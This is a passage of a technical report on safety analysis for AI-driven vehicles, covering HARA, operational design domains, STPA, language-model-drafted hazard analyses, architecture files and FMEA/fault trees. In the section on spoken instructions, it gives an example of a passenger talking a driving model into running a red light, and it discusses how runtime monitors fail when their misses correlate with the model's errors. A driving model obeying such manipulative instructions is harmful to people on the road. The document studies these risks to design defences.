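An outsider can also check parts of a HARA without examining the model, and the one by Pandey and colleagues contains mistakes. They let a van drive on for 3 seconds after losing contact with the server because they calculate that, at 15 mph, it covers 10 metres, the range of its own sensors. It actually covers about 20 metres, so the limit should be at most 1.5 seconds. They also give obstacle detection and braking only a B because the van's emergency brake makes the situation more controllable. This looks circular, since the emergency brake relies on those two functions. They do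 not publish the severity, exposure and controllability ratings behind each grade, so readers cannot recalculate the other grades.

### Stating where the system may operate

The depot's fence and speed limit are part of its operational design domain (ODD). For road vehicles, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition that covers weather, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. Road engineers can take their vocabulary from two taxonomies, ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883, both cited in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026). The concept has spread to railways. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a German rail specification in which one purpose of stating the domain is to determine what the system must sense to detect that it has left the domain.

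Experts usually write the domain by hand early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it automatically from data. Either way, a plain list of conditions may be too coarse for a driving model. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model from their employer, NVIDIA. This vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces an action, here a driving path with a sentence of explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, first clean and then with eight disturbances to the images, including fog, darkness and grainy noise. They allowed the average path error to grow by 15%.

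Across all clips, the model stayed within that allowance up to a noise strength of 50, but not at 70, the strongest tested. The limit was also 50 for lane keeping, but the model stayed within the allowance at 70 when stopping at signals. However, among the cases where a disturbance changed the model's stated reason, 11.8% of the stop-signal paths fell into the two worst of six error bands, compared with 2.9% of the lane-keeping paths.

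The difference in noise limits is weaker evidence than it sounds. The overall limit was 50 because, on the clips with a labelled manoeuvre, the average error at strength 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre over the allowance of 2.209. The difference in severity is larger, although it measures how far the path shifted, not whether the car would have hit anything. It still suggests that a maker who includes light snow in the domain should also say for which manoeuvres.

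### A domain for a general model

Roads and weather cannot describe the limits of a model that can help steer a robot, read an X-ray and write code. Khlaaf proposed a solution in 2023, in a paper posted again in 2026. She would define an operational design domain for general models under five headings:

- the application, such as transport or human health;
- the users and other people involved, including those who label the data;
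- the "vector", meaning the part or interface through which harm arises, such as a sensor or the training data;
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- assets, such as data and equipment.

Assessors work through combinations of these and enter each hazard in a table with its trigger and effects. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missed cancers. The assessors then combine severity and likelihood into a risk index, choose mitigations and recalculate the index.

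Khlaaf mainly argues that each intended use needs its own assessment. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. Testing a general model for every conceivable task is intractable, and she sees no reason to demand it first. Her argument is convincing for engineered products, because the maker of a warehouse robot, for example, knows what the robot is for. An assessor would learn little about the robot's arm from a certificate that the model inside is safe in general.

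Her proposal leaves two gaps. First, she says that determining the likelihood of these hazards is an open problem, so the risk index has at most one reliable input. Second, the headings help people find hazards but don't define a boundary that a product can detect. A car can sense falling snow and pull over, but no sensor can detect that a system has left "human health". For a physical product, someone still has to turn the headings into measurable conditions.

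### When the passenger can say anything

Hazards are harder to analyse in a car that takes spoken instructions, because nobody can list everything a passenger might say. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) extended HARA to one such system, SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator. They list five functions, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they consider what a dangerous instruction could cause. Unlike an ordinary HARA, theirs also includes "safe events", the outcomes to expect when the car obeys a harmless instruction.

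This works because the car can do far fewer things than a passenger can say. "Back up a little" and "I dropped my hat behind us" both make the car reverse if it obeys. The maker can therefore leave the passenger's language unrestricted and set limits on each manoeuvre, for example that the car reverses only at walking pace and with a clear view behind. Rismani and colleagues did something similar for image generators. Their analysis needed a clearer boundary than "use of the demo", so they drew it around one output, a storyboard for a video, where somebody controls the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

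Yu and colleagues also conclude that whether an instruction is safe depends heavily on context, and that instructions therefore need explicit labels as safe or dangerous. Each label has to apply to a manoeuvre in a particular situation rather than to the instruction alone, because "reverse" is harmless on an empty drive but deadly with a child behind the car.

Limiting the car's manoeuvres does not prevent every hazard. Suppose a passenger says, "That light is broken, just go." Crossing a junction is a permitted manoeuvre, and the danger is that the model now treats the light as broken. A component that the passenger can't talk to therefore has to check the light. Another option is to let instructions restrict what the car may do but never expand it. *Vision and Language* (2026) found clear safety benefits when people used language to write constraints on the planned motion, though unclear,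 conflicting or unsafe instructions remain a problem for future work. Under such a rule, a passenger could ask the car to keep further from cyclists but could not make it run a red light. The car would also refuse some reasonable requests.

The case study shows how to organise such an analysis, but it doesn't show that SimLingo is safe. Yu and colleagues don't report a measured rate of SimLingo rejecting dangerous instructions, and all its driving takes place in simulation.

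### Analysing control with STPA

In the traffic-light example, no component has malfunctioned. Analysts can look for such cases with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas based on the idea that accidents come not only from broken parts but also from inadequate control. Rismani and colleagues describe its four steps, which can be applied to a hypothetical robotaxi. A vision-language-action model processes the passenger's speech and plans the path, while a conventional emergency braking system monitors the road ahead.

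To define the purpose of the analysis, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw the boundary of what they can control, and list the hazards within it. The loss here is death or injury. The boundary includes the car, its passenger and a remote operator. One hazard is that the car moves towards a person who is within its stopping distance.

The control diagram shows who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The passenger instructs the foundation model, which commands the steering and motor, and the emergency brake can override the model. Cameras send data to the model, and the model gives spoken explanations to the passenger. Each controller has a way of deciding and a representation of the process it controls, called its process model. The diagram shows the foundation model as a single box.

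It can be hard to decide who is in control. Rismani and colleagues found that the sepsis alert is nominally advice but effectively becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to act on it. A remote operator with two seconds to approve each manoeuvre would be in a similar position to those doctors.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. This is the result for "reverse":

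| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The model reverses while a child is behind the car |
| Not given when needed | The model stays put on a tram track with the road ahead blocked |
| Given too early or too late | The model reverses before the passenger has closed the door |
| Continued too long or stopped too soon | The model keeps reversing after someone steps behind the car |

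The maker can't have the model refuse every request to reverse, because refusing is unsafe in some situations, such as on the tram track.

Finally, the analysts write **loss scenarios**, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the case of the child behind the car, the model may have failed to detect her. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models may hallucinate objects or misread traffic, which can cause phantom braking or missed pedestrians. But the accident could also happen even if every part meets its specification. The passenger assumes that the car checks behind itself. In all the model's training drives, a human driver looked back before reversing, so the model learned to treat a request to reverse as a sign that the way is clear. The emergency brake works as designed, but it only detects obstacles ahead. The analysts would therefore require a separate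 rear sensor that stops the car whatever the model commands.

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis alert, to an algorithm that learns insulin doses for an artificial pancreas, and to image generators. They conclude that the steps work for AI with some adaptations. The most relevant adaptation adds scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards. They consider these scenarios unique to AI, although a conventional supplier can also ship an update that nobody analysed. Only the image generators were foundation models, and they cannot injure anyone directly, so the study gives limited evidence about a foundation model inside a machine.

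The results also depend on the analysts. In all three cases the lead author carried out the steps, and her colleagues and subject experts checked the results. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts work on a system and compare their lists.

That multiplies an already large workload. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. This workload helps explain why engineers want a language model to write the drafts.

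### Letting a language model draft the analysis

Language models seem useful for working through a checklist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used one to check whether each control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short. The model produced a list of problems for practitioners to review.

Language models do much worse at grading the risks. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial car projects, all about a motor producing unintended drive force. Certified safety engineers had written the original analyses, and two engineers independently reviewed each case. Wu and colleagues then gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5, the scenarios from a test set of 1,000 cases and asked them to describe and grade each hazard, with three solved cases as examples. They tested each model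 with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning, for a total of 18 set-ups.

The best set-up scored 0.261 out of 1 for the ASIL, on a measure that gives rare grades the same weight as common ones. A few simple rules about speed, distance and road type scored 0.171, which was better than 5 of the 18 set-ups. The errors often understated the risk. The models graded 14.9% of the cases that engineers had graded A, B or C as QM, and this rose to 41.0% when the models wrote out their reasoning. A false QM is dangerous because it removes the safety requirements that the hazard calls for.

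The models often misjudged controllability. In one case, a car was already slowing down from 40 km/h when the fault occurred, with a person crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this fairly controllable and assigned ASIL B, while the model rated it hardly controllable and assigned ASIL D. Severity and exposure were the same in both assessments. The model's error would have cost the maker money, but overestimating controllability could lead to someone's death.

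In their written descriptions, the models identified the people at risk well, scoring above 0.9 in 16 of the 18 set-ups. But no set-up scored above 0.2 for matching the engineers' account of the chain of causes. Wu and colleagues conclude that models often produce plausible hazard narratives, which is hard to reconcile with these low scores unless "plausible" means little more than well written. Some of the low scores may be unfair. In one published example, the engineers' reference includes a downhill road that is missing from the printed scenario. The benchmark also covers only one kind of malfunction.

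Better tools can prevent some of these failures. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes one. For each control action, the tool creates four empty slots, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The tool also records the model version and blocks the finished report if automatic checks find errors, such as a vague constraint or a reference to an unverified standard. An engineer can override the block but has to give a reason.

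These checks can find an empty slot, but they would not detect a wrong controllability grade in a well-written entry. A rule on machine-drafted analyses should therefore treat proposing hazards and grading them differently. It could let a language model propose hazards, unsafe actions and scenarios, but require a named engineer to grade severity, exposure and controllability before seeing any grade from the model, because people tend to accept a confident suggestion. This would add little work for a system like the depot, which has eight events. The maker should also keep the full prompts and answers. By default, Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores only their digital fingerprints, which let an auditor detect a changed text but not read the original.

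### What a standard could require

A standard could require the maker to state the domain as conditions that the product can detect, along with the manoeuvres allowed under them. An assessor can then pick a stated limit, such as "no falling snow", and ask for a test in which the car detects snow and responds as specified. The standard should not demand a complete list of situations, because nobody could write one. For a product that takes instructions, the maker would list the actions that an instruction can trigger and the conditions for each.

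There is little reason to delay requiring hazard analysis at the level of the product. The depot study shows that engineers can carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) without looking inside the controller. Its mistakes also show that the standard should require the maker to record the severity, exposure and controllability of each event, with reasons, so that somebody else can check them. A general assessment from the model's supplier can't replace the maker's, because the supplier may not know what the model will be steering.

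To cover hazards from interactions, the standard could require the maker to consider each of the four ways every command from the model could be unsafe, including cases in which every part works as specified. An assessor can easily see whether entries are missing, but judging their quality takes expertise. Having two analysts work separately and compare their lists would help with judging quality. The standard could name STPA as one accepted method, but making it compulsory would be premature because there is little evidence from physical products with foundation models.

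The maker should also have to repeat the analysis when something relevant changes. Repeating all of it after every retraining would be expensive and mostly pointless, because new weights do not change facts such as how badly a van at 25 mph injures a pedestrian. But they can create new ways for the model to drive the van towards a pedestrian, so the maker should at least review the loss scenarios. If an update lets the model do something new, such as reverse, the maker also needs to revise the control diagram and the unsafe actions. An accident or near miss that the analysis did not anticipate should also trigger a review.

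The hazard analysis should be repeated when operating conditions change, as well as when the software does. If the depot runs its vans at up to 25 mph and opens its gate to pedestrians, three safety goals rise from ASIL A to ASIL C even if the code stays the same.

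## Documenting the architecture of a model

The robotaxi's control diagram showed its foundation model as a single box, and the analysts could still find the missing rear sensor. A single box is much less useful in an FMEA or a fault tree. The FMEA would have one row, "model outputs a wrong path", and the fault tree would end in one event with nothing below it. Pitale and colleagues therefore make what they call architectural transparency a precondition for their analysis, meaning that analysts need to see enough of a model's parts and interfaces to identify the paths along which a failure could spread.

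### Wiring, reasons and weights

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates video of traffic scenes. The model compresses the footage from each camera separately, and a much larger network then combines the views. If mud covers the rear camera, the damage stays in that camera's compressed footage until the larger network combines the views, and it can then reach the predicted front view. An analyst can work this out from the architecture without knowing what any number in the compressed footage means, and she also learns which interface to test.

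Interpretability means knowing why a model gave a particular output, such as why it missed a certain cyclist. An analyst can have a complete diagram of the model's architecture and still not know this. Explainability for users aims to give an account that a driver or passenger can follow. The driving model Alpamayo R1 produces sentences such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking", which may reassure a passenger but do not describe how the model is built.

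Publishing a model's weights doesn't make its architecture transparent. A reader can't tell from the weights what data the developers used, how precisely the car's computer stores the weights, or what happens if the path arrives late. A maker can document all of this without releasing the weights.

ISO/PAS 8800 already depends on a description of the architecture. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) quotes the standard's chain of events, in which a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, causing an error in an AI component that can then propagate through the AI system. Developers have to identify these errors, faults and insufficiencies in their safety analysis, which is hard without a list of components and connections.

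### The reference architecture

Pitale and colleagues apply their method to a reference architecture, a generic driving model with seven blocks. Several blocks use diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data, and generates new data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. A U-Net is a network that shrinks an image-like grid of numbers and then expands it.

| Block | Input | Output |
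|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Frames from several cameras | A compact latent representation |
| Latent diffusion | Noisy latents or the encoder's output, plus conditions such as the car's own motion | Latents of the future scene, with the noise removed |
| U-Net | Noisy latents and conditions | Refined latents |
| Latent denoiser | Noisy latents | Final latents |
| Decoder | Denoised latents | Video frames |
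| Trajectory planner | Features from the encoder or the U-Net | Points for the car to drive through, for example six |
| Text conditioning | Commands or labels in words | A numerical code that steers the other blocks |

In the example of the pedestrian in falling snow, the encoder compresses the images that contain her, and the generative blocks predict how the scene will continue. The decoder turns that prediction into video that people can watch. The planner uses features from inside the model to output a path, which should stop short of her.

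Pitale and colleagues assembled this model from the published descriptions of GAIA-2 and GenAD, and no car drives with it. Neither source is a complete driving system. GAIA-2 is a simulator whose inputs include the car's speed and steering, and it has no planner. GenAD also predicts video. In *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) added a small planner to it as an experiment. On recorded drives, the planner's average path error was 1.23 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD, an end-to-end planner that used more cameras.

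Some rows of the table overlap, and parts from different models cannot always be combined. In GenAD, the U-Net is the denoiser, and running it repeatedly is the latent diffusion, so three of the seven rows describe one network. GAIA-2 has no U-Net, and GenAD's U-Net could not process GAIA-2's latents without retraining, because the two models were trained with different encoders.

GenAD's planner reads features that the first half of the U-Net computes from two past frames, and it never receives the predicted video. If that video shows a pedestrian who isn't there, the planner will not brake for her. An analyst who assumed that the blocks form a simple chain from camera to path would wrongly expect the planner to brake. According to *World Models* (2026), it is also an open question whether realistic video prediction improves planning or only supplies extra training data. The reference architecture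 is therefore suitable for practising an analysis, but it can't provide evidence about any car on the road.

### What an architecture file could contain

A standard could require the maker to keep an architecture file with the following entries. Each entry is paired with a check that an assessor could carry out, because a requirement must be objectively verifiable.

| Entry | What the maker records | How an assessor can check it |
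|---|---|---|
| Blocks and interfaces | Each block's function, inputs and outputs, and which blocks the developers trained together | Run the model and compare the data at each interface with the file |
| Numerical precision | Bits per number in each block, and the method of rounding | Inspect the compiled model in the product |
| Training data lineage | Origin of the data and labels, and any earlier models whose weights the blocks inherit | Trace a sample of training examples to their source |
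| Conditioning inputs | Every input besides the sensor data, its permitted values, and what happens without it | Remove or falsify each input |
| Timing | Longest delay from image to path on the product's own computer | Measure the delay under full load |
| Fallback paths | What takes over if a block fails, is late, or produces a path that a check rejects | Stop each block and watch the product |

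**Interfaces.** GAIA-2's encoder turns 24 frames from one camera, about 31 million numbers, into 80,640 numbers arranged in a grid, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels over 8 frames. These details fully describe the interface's format. The file should also record where the model uses random numbers. Even after training, GAIA-2's encoder draws its output at random from a distribution, so the same footage can produce slightly different results. An investigator would need the random seed to replay an accident.

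**Precision.** Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model fits on a car's computer. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. Pitale and colleagues warn that the lost precision could degrade performance in safety-critical situations, and suggest 8 bits for critical blocks and 4 for others. The file should therefore state how many bits each block uses. It should also state which version the developers tested, because results from an unquantised model on a workstation may not hold for the quantised model in the car.

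GenAD shows how long a model's lineage can be. It began as SDXL, an image generator trained on general material such as portraits and paintings. Yang and colleagues then trained it on 2,059 hours of driving video, of which 1,747 came from YouTube. A vision-language model wrote captions for the YouTube frames, and a classifier labelled each four-second clip with one of 14 types of driving action. If the classifier often confuses two actions, GenAD learns the same confusion. The claim that the videos cover at least 40 countries is based on a language model's analysis of their titles. This is acceptable in a research paper, but an assessor should know it before accepting geographic coverage as evidence for an operational design domain.

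A missing conditioning input can be dangerous because the model may not signal that it is missing. Russell and colleagues trained GAIA-2 to handle missing inputs by withholding each type of conditioning input 80% of the time. If nobody specifies which way another vehicle is facing, the model generates a plausible direction. This is useful in a simulator, but a planner trained the same way could lose its speed-limit input while controlling a car and continue with a guessed limit. The maker should therefore have to state what the car does instead of guessing.

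*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) treats timing as one of the two most pressing problems for language models in cars. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report that Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre graphics processor. The path it produced covered only the next 6.4 seconds, so it would have expired before the model finished computing it. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 110 metres in 8 seconds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj were doing research and made no claim about speed in a vehicle, so the file should give times for the product's own hardware. For a diffusion model, it should also give the number of denoising steps. GAIA-2 uses 50, and using fewer saves time but can reduce quality.

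It is easy to leave a system's fallback behavior out of its architectural documentation. For example, Pitale and colleagues add a component to their architecture that picks the highest-confidence path among those that pass the safety checks, but they do not explain what the car does if no path passes.

### Existing forms of documentation

Several existing forms of documentation cover parts of such a file. ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010 is a general standard for architecture descriptions. Under it, authors identify the people with an interest in a system, list their concerns, and describe the system in views that address those concerns. One concern could be how a failure in one block might reach the brakes, and the architecture file would be the view that addresses it. But authors choose the concerns and views themselves, so the standard does not guarantee that anyone will record precision or timing.

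A model card is a short summary of a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. It usually treats the model as one unit, so it helps a buyer choose a model but doesn't help an analyst trace a failure. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a product, with their versions and suppliers. If someone discovered a defect in SDXL, a maker could search these inventories for every product built on its weights. The inventory is less useful for analysing how a failure spreads, because it doesn't have to show how the components connect.

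Classifications of AI techniques help even less with documenting a model's architecture. For example, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) provides a common vocabulary for aviation, but its scope statement excludes guidance, objectives and safety considerations.

The closest match is the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its minimum contents, including:

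- how the software components "build on or feed into each other";
- the hardware on which the system is meant to run;
- where the training data came from, how the provider selected them, and how people or programs labelled them;
- pre-trained systems from third parties, and how the provider used or modified them;
- changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance.

This covers much of the first and third entries in the architecture file. Annex IV does not name numerical precision, timing or fallback paths. A careful provider might include them under design specifications or hardware, but an assessor could not cite a specific requirement for them. The requirements are also general enough to allow very different levels of detail. A provider could claim to have described how the components feed into each other with a diagram of three boxes or one of thirty.

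Annex IV does not directly apply to the driving example either. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk AI from most of its provisions if the AI is in a product covered by the laws in Section B of its Annex I. In the original 2024 Act, that section included cars and civil aircraft. For products covered by the laws in Section A, providers must prepare one set of documents for both the AI Act and the product's own legislation, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. An architecture file could be a chapter in that set. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. This could be a problem if the form omits the connections between blocks, because a small company's robot can injure people as seriously as a large company's.

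### Do faults follow the blocks?

The case for an architecture file depends on three premises: safety analysis needs identifiable parts, a block diagram supplies them, and faults follow the block boundaries. If they hold, an analyst who examines each block will find what can go wrong.

FMEA and FTA need identifiable parts, but not every method does. The analysis in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) starts with a dangerous behaviour of the car and works backwards through the conventional software to an AI component, where it sets a limit on how often the component may make the relevant error. A maker can therefore derive a testable requirement for a model without describing the model's internals. This method doesn't explain how the model might exceed that limit, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* leaves the modular analysis of end-to-end models to future work.

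The person who draws a block diagram decides how to divide the model into parts. GAIA-2's large network holds about 97% of the model's parameters and would normally appear as one box. Someone could instead draw each of its 22 similar layers as a box, but a layer has no separate function whose failures an analyst could list. A sensible rule would be to divide the model only as far as the maker can state and test a function for each block.

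The weakest premise is that faults follow the boundaries between blocks. Joint training adjusts all the blocks together to reduce the error in the final path, which doesn't ensure that the block labelled "perception" does all the perceiving. Suppose that block is bad at detecting pedestrians in snow. Training might reduce the error by making the planner slow down whenever the road is white, without improving the perception block. Analysts using FMEA would then wrongly attribute the success to perception, and a later change to the planner could bring the danger back.

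This is inferred from how training works and has not been measured, and it is unclear how often it happens in driving models. Developers can reduce the problem by giving each block its own training target, such as marking every pedestrian on a map. Still, GenAD gives a reason for caution. Pitale and colleagues list its "causal temporal attention" as the part that mispredicts how other road users move. Yang and colleagues put beside it two more layers that spread information across the image, because objects in driving video move too far between frames for the temporal layer to follow on its own. A wrong prediction of movement could therefore come from any of the three layers.

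The objection applies less to most of the reference architecture than to a true end-to-end model. Russell and colleagues trained GAIA-2's encoder and decoder separately from its large network, and Yang and colleagues trained their planner without changing the rest of GenAD. GAIA-2's encoder therefore has a separate task, compressing video so that the decoder can rebuild it. That task still differs from the one that matters for safety, because a distant pedestrian who fills part of one 32-by-32-pixel patch could disappear from the compressed version with almost no effect on the average quality of the rebuilt video.

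### Testing the boundaries

Block diagrams can still be useful when a block's name is misleading, because engineers can observe what crosses the block's boundary, disturb it, and measure what changes in later blocks. With GAIA-2, for example, an engineer could encode footage of a pedestrian in snow, decode it, and check whether she still appears. If she does, the encoder probably preserved her, and the search for a fault can move to later blocks. The test isn't conclusive, because developers train such decoders to produce realistic pictures, and a decoder might fill in a person whom the encoding barely records.

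In a larger experiment, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo R1's camera images and compared the model's written explanation and path for each clip with those from the clean images. The path shifted by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. These figures appear to combine the shifts at all 64 points of the path, so they correspond to roughly 0.5 and 2.7 metres at a typical point.

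A shifted path is not always worse. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but increased the average error relative to the recorded drive by only 5 centimetres. Whether or not such signals would improve a monitor in a moving car, the experiment shows that engineers can measure how a disturbance spreads through a large model without understanding its parameters.

Working backwards from a symptom to its cause is much harder. Priyadershi and colleagues applied seven types of disturbance to the same set of clips and found an effect for all seven when they compared clean and disturbed runs. But when they trained a model to identify the disturbance from downstream signals, it was right 30.4% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% it would have scored by always guessing the most common type. In one case, an overly bright image substantially changed the path as the car approached a stop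 signal, but the written explanation stayed the same and a popular method for ranking causes placed brightness eighth.

An assessor who receives only recordings from a model's interfaces may therefore learn little about causes. She also needs to be able to change the data at an interface and rerun the model. Both studies disturbed only the camera images, so applying this conclusion to interfaces inside a model is an extrapolation. The extrapolation seems modest for GenAD, where an engineer could alter the features passed to the planner and see how the planned path responds.

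The architecture file should record how much each boundary between blocks can be trusted. For every block, the maker would state its function, what in the training constrains it to that function, and which test confirms it. If there is no such test, the analyst should merge the block with its neighbour. A fully end-to-end model might then be documented as only two or three blocks. That would make an FMEA less informative but less misleading, and give the maker a reason to build models with testable parts.

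### Disclosure to an assessor

Wayve published the layer structure, compression factors and training schedule of its GAIA-2 model. This weakens the objection that an architecture file would reveal a maker's design to competitors, at least for the block diagram. Wayve trained the model on an internal dataset and described one source of conditioning inputs only as a proprietary driving model. This example suggests that data and some components are more sensitive than the overall structure. However, GAIA-2 is a simulator, and a company may be more protective of the model that drives its cars.

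One compromise is to give the full file only to an assessor. Technical documentation under the EU AI Act is already meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess products under EU law. The assessor wouldn't need a copy of the weights, because she could visit the maker, choose the disturbances herself, and watch the model's response on the maker's computers. A maker that buys its model could not offer this alone and would depend on what its supplier is obliged to provide.

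When documentation is confidential, fewer people can find mistakes in it. Anyone can discover that three blocks of the reference architecture are one network in GenAD, because both descriptions are public. A confidential file might have only one outside reader, who may be paid by the maker and may specialize in brakes or electronics rather than neural networks.

The maker could therefore publish a short version with the block diagram, the function of each block, and a summary of the tests that support this description. It would share layer sizes, datasets and access to the running model only with the assessor. A competitor would gain little from learning that a planner reads features from a separately trained encoder, but an outside engineer could use that fact to challenge a fault tree that shows the planner reading the predicted video.

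## Analysing failures inside the model

Once a maker has listed a model's blocks and interfaces, engineers can ask how each block might fail and how far the failure would spread. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from failures in the blocks and traces their effects, while fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from a harm and traces its possible causes. Pitale and colleagues adapted both methods to their reference architecture and called the result HySAFE-AI. They published the scores they gave each failure, so anyone can check which parts of the classical methods still work on a driving model.

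### The two methods on an ordinary machine

An FMEA is mostly a table that a team fills in. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), a trial in children's hospital care, describes the steps. The team maps the process, lists what can go wrong at each step with its causes and effects, scores each failure, and then decides what to change. When analysing a machine, the team lists its parts instead of mapping a process.

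The team applies guidewords to the output of the guillotine's light curtain. Guidewords are short prompts such as "missing value", "incorrect value" or "value too high". "Missing value" means that the curtain sends no stop signal when a hand breaks the beam. A welded relay contact could cause this, and the knife would then keep moving.

The team then gives the failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures the harm, occurrence (O) measures how often the failure happens, and detection (D) measures how likely it is to go unnoticed. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000. If the team gives the welded relay an S of 10, an O of 2 and a D of 3 (invented figures), its RPN is 60. The team addresses the failures with the highest RPNs first.

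To build a fault tree, the analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and identifies what could cause it. She joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if they must all occur together. She repeats this for each cause until dividing it further would not be useful. In a simple guillotine, the knife injures a hand if somebody reaches in AND at least one of three technical failures occurs: the curtain fails to signal, OR the controller fails to act on the signal, OR the valve sticks. Each of these technical failures is a single point of failure because it defeats the protection on its own.

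An analyst who has failure probabilities adds them at an OR gate, as long as they are small, and multiplies them at an AND gate. Two valves that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million demands. This holds only if no shared cause, such as dirty hydraulic oil, can make both fail.

### What HySAFE-AI changes

Pitale and colleagues keep the guidewords and link each one to a general AI failure mode, then to the form it takes in driving. "Incorrect value" maps to hallucination, which in a car means detecting an obstacle or pedestrian that isn't there, and to temporal reasoning failure, where the model mispredicts how other road users will move. "Missing value" maps to quantisation effects, for example when a model stored with fewer bits fails to detect the edge of the road in unusual light. Pitale and colleagues intend the general failure modes to carry over to other industries,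 where only the driving-specific step would change.

The method's list of AI failure modes is more useful than its guidewords, which contribute little. The guideword "Incorrect value" appears in six of the eight rows of the finished table, for problems as different as phantom pedestrians and mislabelled training data. A team with only that prompt would be unlikely to think of all of them.

HySAFE-AI replaces the single event that would stand for an end-to-end model in an ordinary fault tree with failures in the separate blocks and in what passes between them. A tree in this style, invented here for a car that brakes hard on an empty motorway, could join these causes with an OR gate:

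- quantisation puts a phantom obstacle into the features that the planner reads;
- a scene unlike the training data does the same;
- the planner commands a stop although its input is correct;
- the text conditioning turns a passenger's remark into a command to stop.

Any one of the four failures is enough to cause phantom braking. Pitale and colleagues then add a monitor that estimates how far to trust the model, an evaluator that checks each path against rules and physics, and an arbitrator that picks a path that has passed those checks. With these additions, phantom braking occurs only if the model perceives a phantom object and the system also fails to reject the resulting path.

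How much the monitor helps depends on whether its misses are independent of the phantoms. Suppose phantoms would make the car brake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100. The car then brakes for a phantom once in 100,000 hours. But if fog causes most of the phantoms and also confuses the monitor, so that it misses half of them, the car brakes for a phantom once in 2,000 hours. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes the same problem among AI agents. Those built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their reliabilities gives a wrong answer.

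A fault tree can also allow for failures that spread only some of the time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends an earlier tree by giving each path a probability, though these probabilities would still have to be measured.

Drawing the fault tree makes the analyst check how the components are connected. One row of the table in HySAFE-AI places phantom objects in the "predicted images" and gives false obstacle detection as the effect. In GenAD, however, the planner never receives those images. The table doesn't trace the path from the phantom objects to the planner, though architectural transparency was supposed to make that possible.

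### One row in full

The first row of the HySAFE-AI table covers the latent denoiser, which removes noise from the model's internal representation of the coming scene. Quantisation rounds the denoiser's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The rounding removes fine detail, so the denoiser distinguishes noise from signal incorrectly, and the scene it produces can include a pedestrian crossing a highway that is actually empty.

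Pitale and colleagues rate this failure 9 for severity, because a false detection may trigger an emergency manoeuvre and a severe accident. They rate it 7 for occurrence, because the model often has trouble with inputs unlike its training data, and 4 for detection, because the phantoms look plausible. The RPN is 9 × 7 × 4 = 252.

They then add a monitor whose uncertainty estimates are calibrated for the quantised model. This lowers the detection score from 4 to 1 and the RPN from 252 to 63 (9 × 7 × 1).

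The reasons given don't fit the scores very well. Unfamiliar inputs can cause hallucinations with or without quantisation, so they don't explain why occurrence is 7 in this row but 6 in the row for ordinary hallucinations. Pitale and colleagues describe detection as challenging, yet their detection score of 4 is in the easier half of the scale. The new score of 1 implies that the monitor notices almost every plausible phantom, but they report no test of the monitor.

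The other seven rows follow the same pattern:

| Element | Failure in the car | S × O × D | Proposed measure | New RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal temporal attention | Mispredicts other road users in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | Check that successive predictions are consistent | 63 |
| Training dataset, out of date | Fails to recognise e-scooters or new kinds of bike | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | Collect new cases, retrain and update the model | 54 |
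| Latent denoiser | Hallucinates objects without any quantisation | 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 | Estimate uncertainty | 54 |
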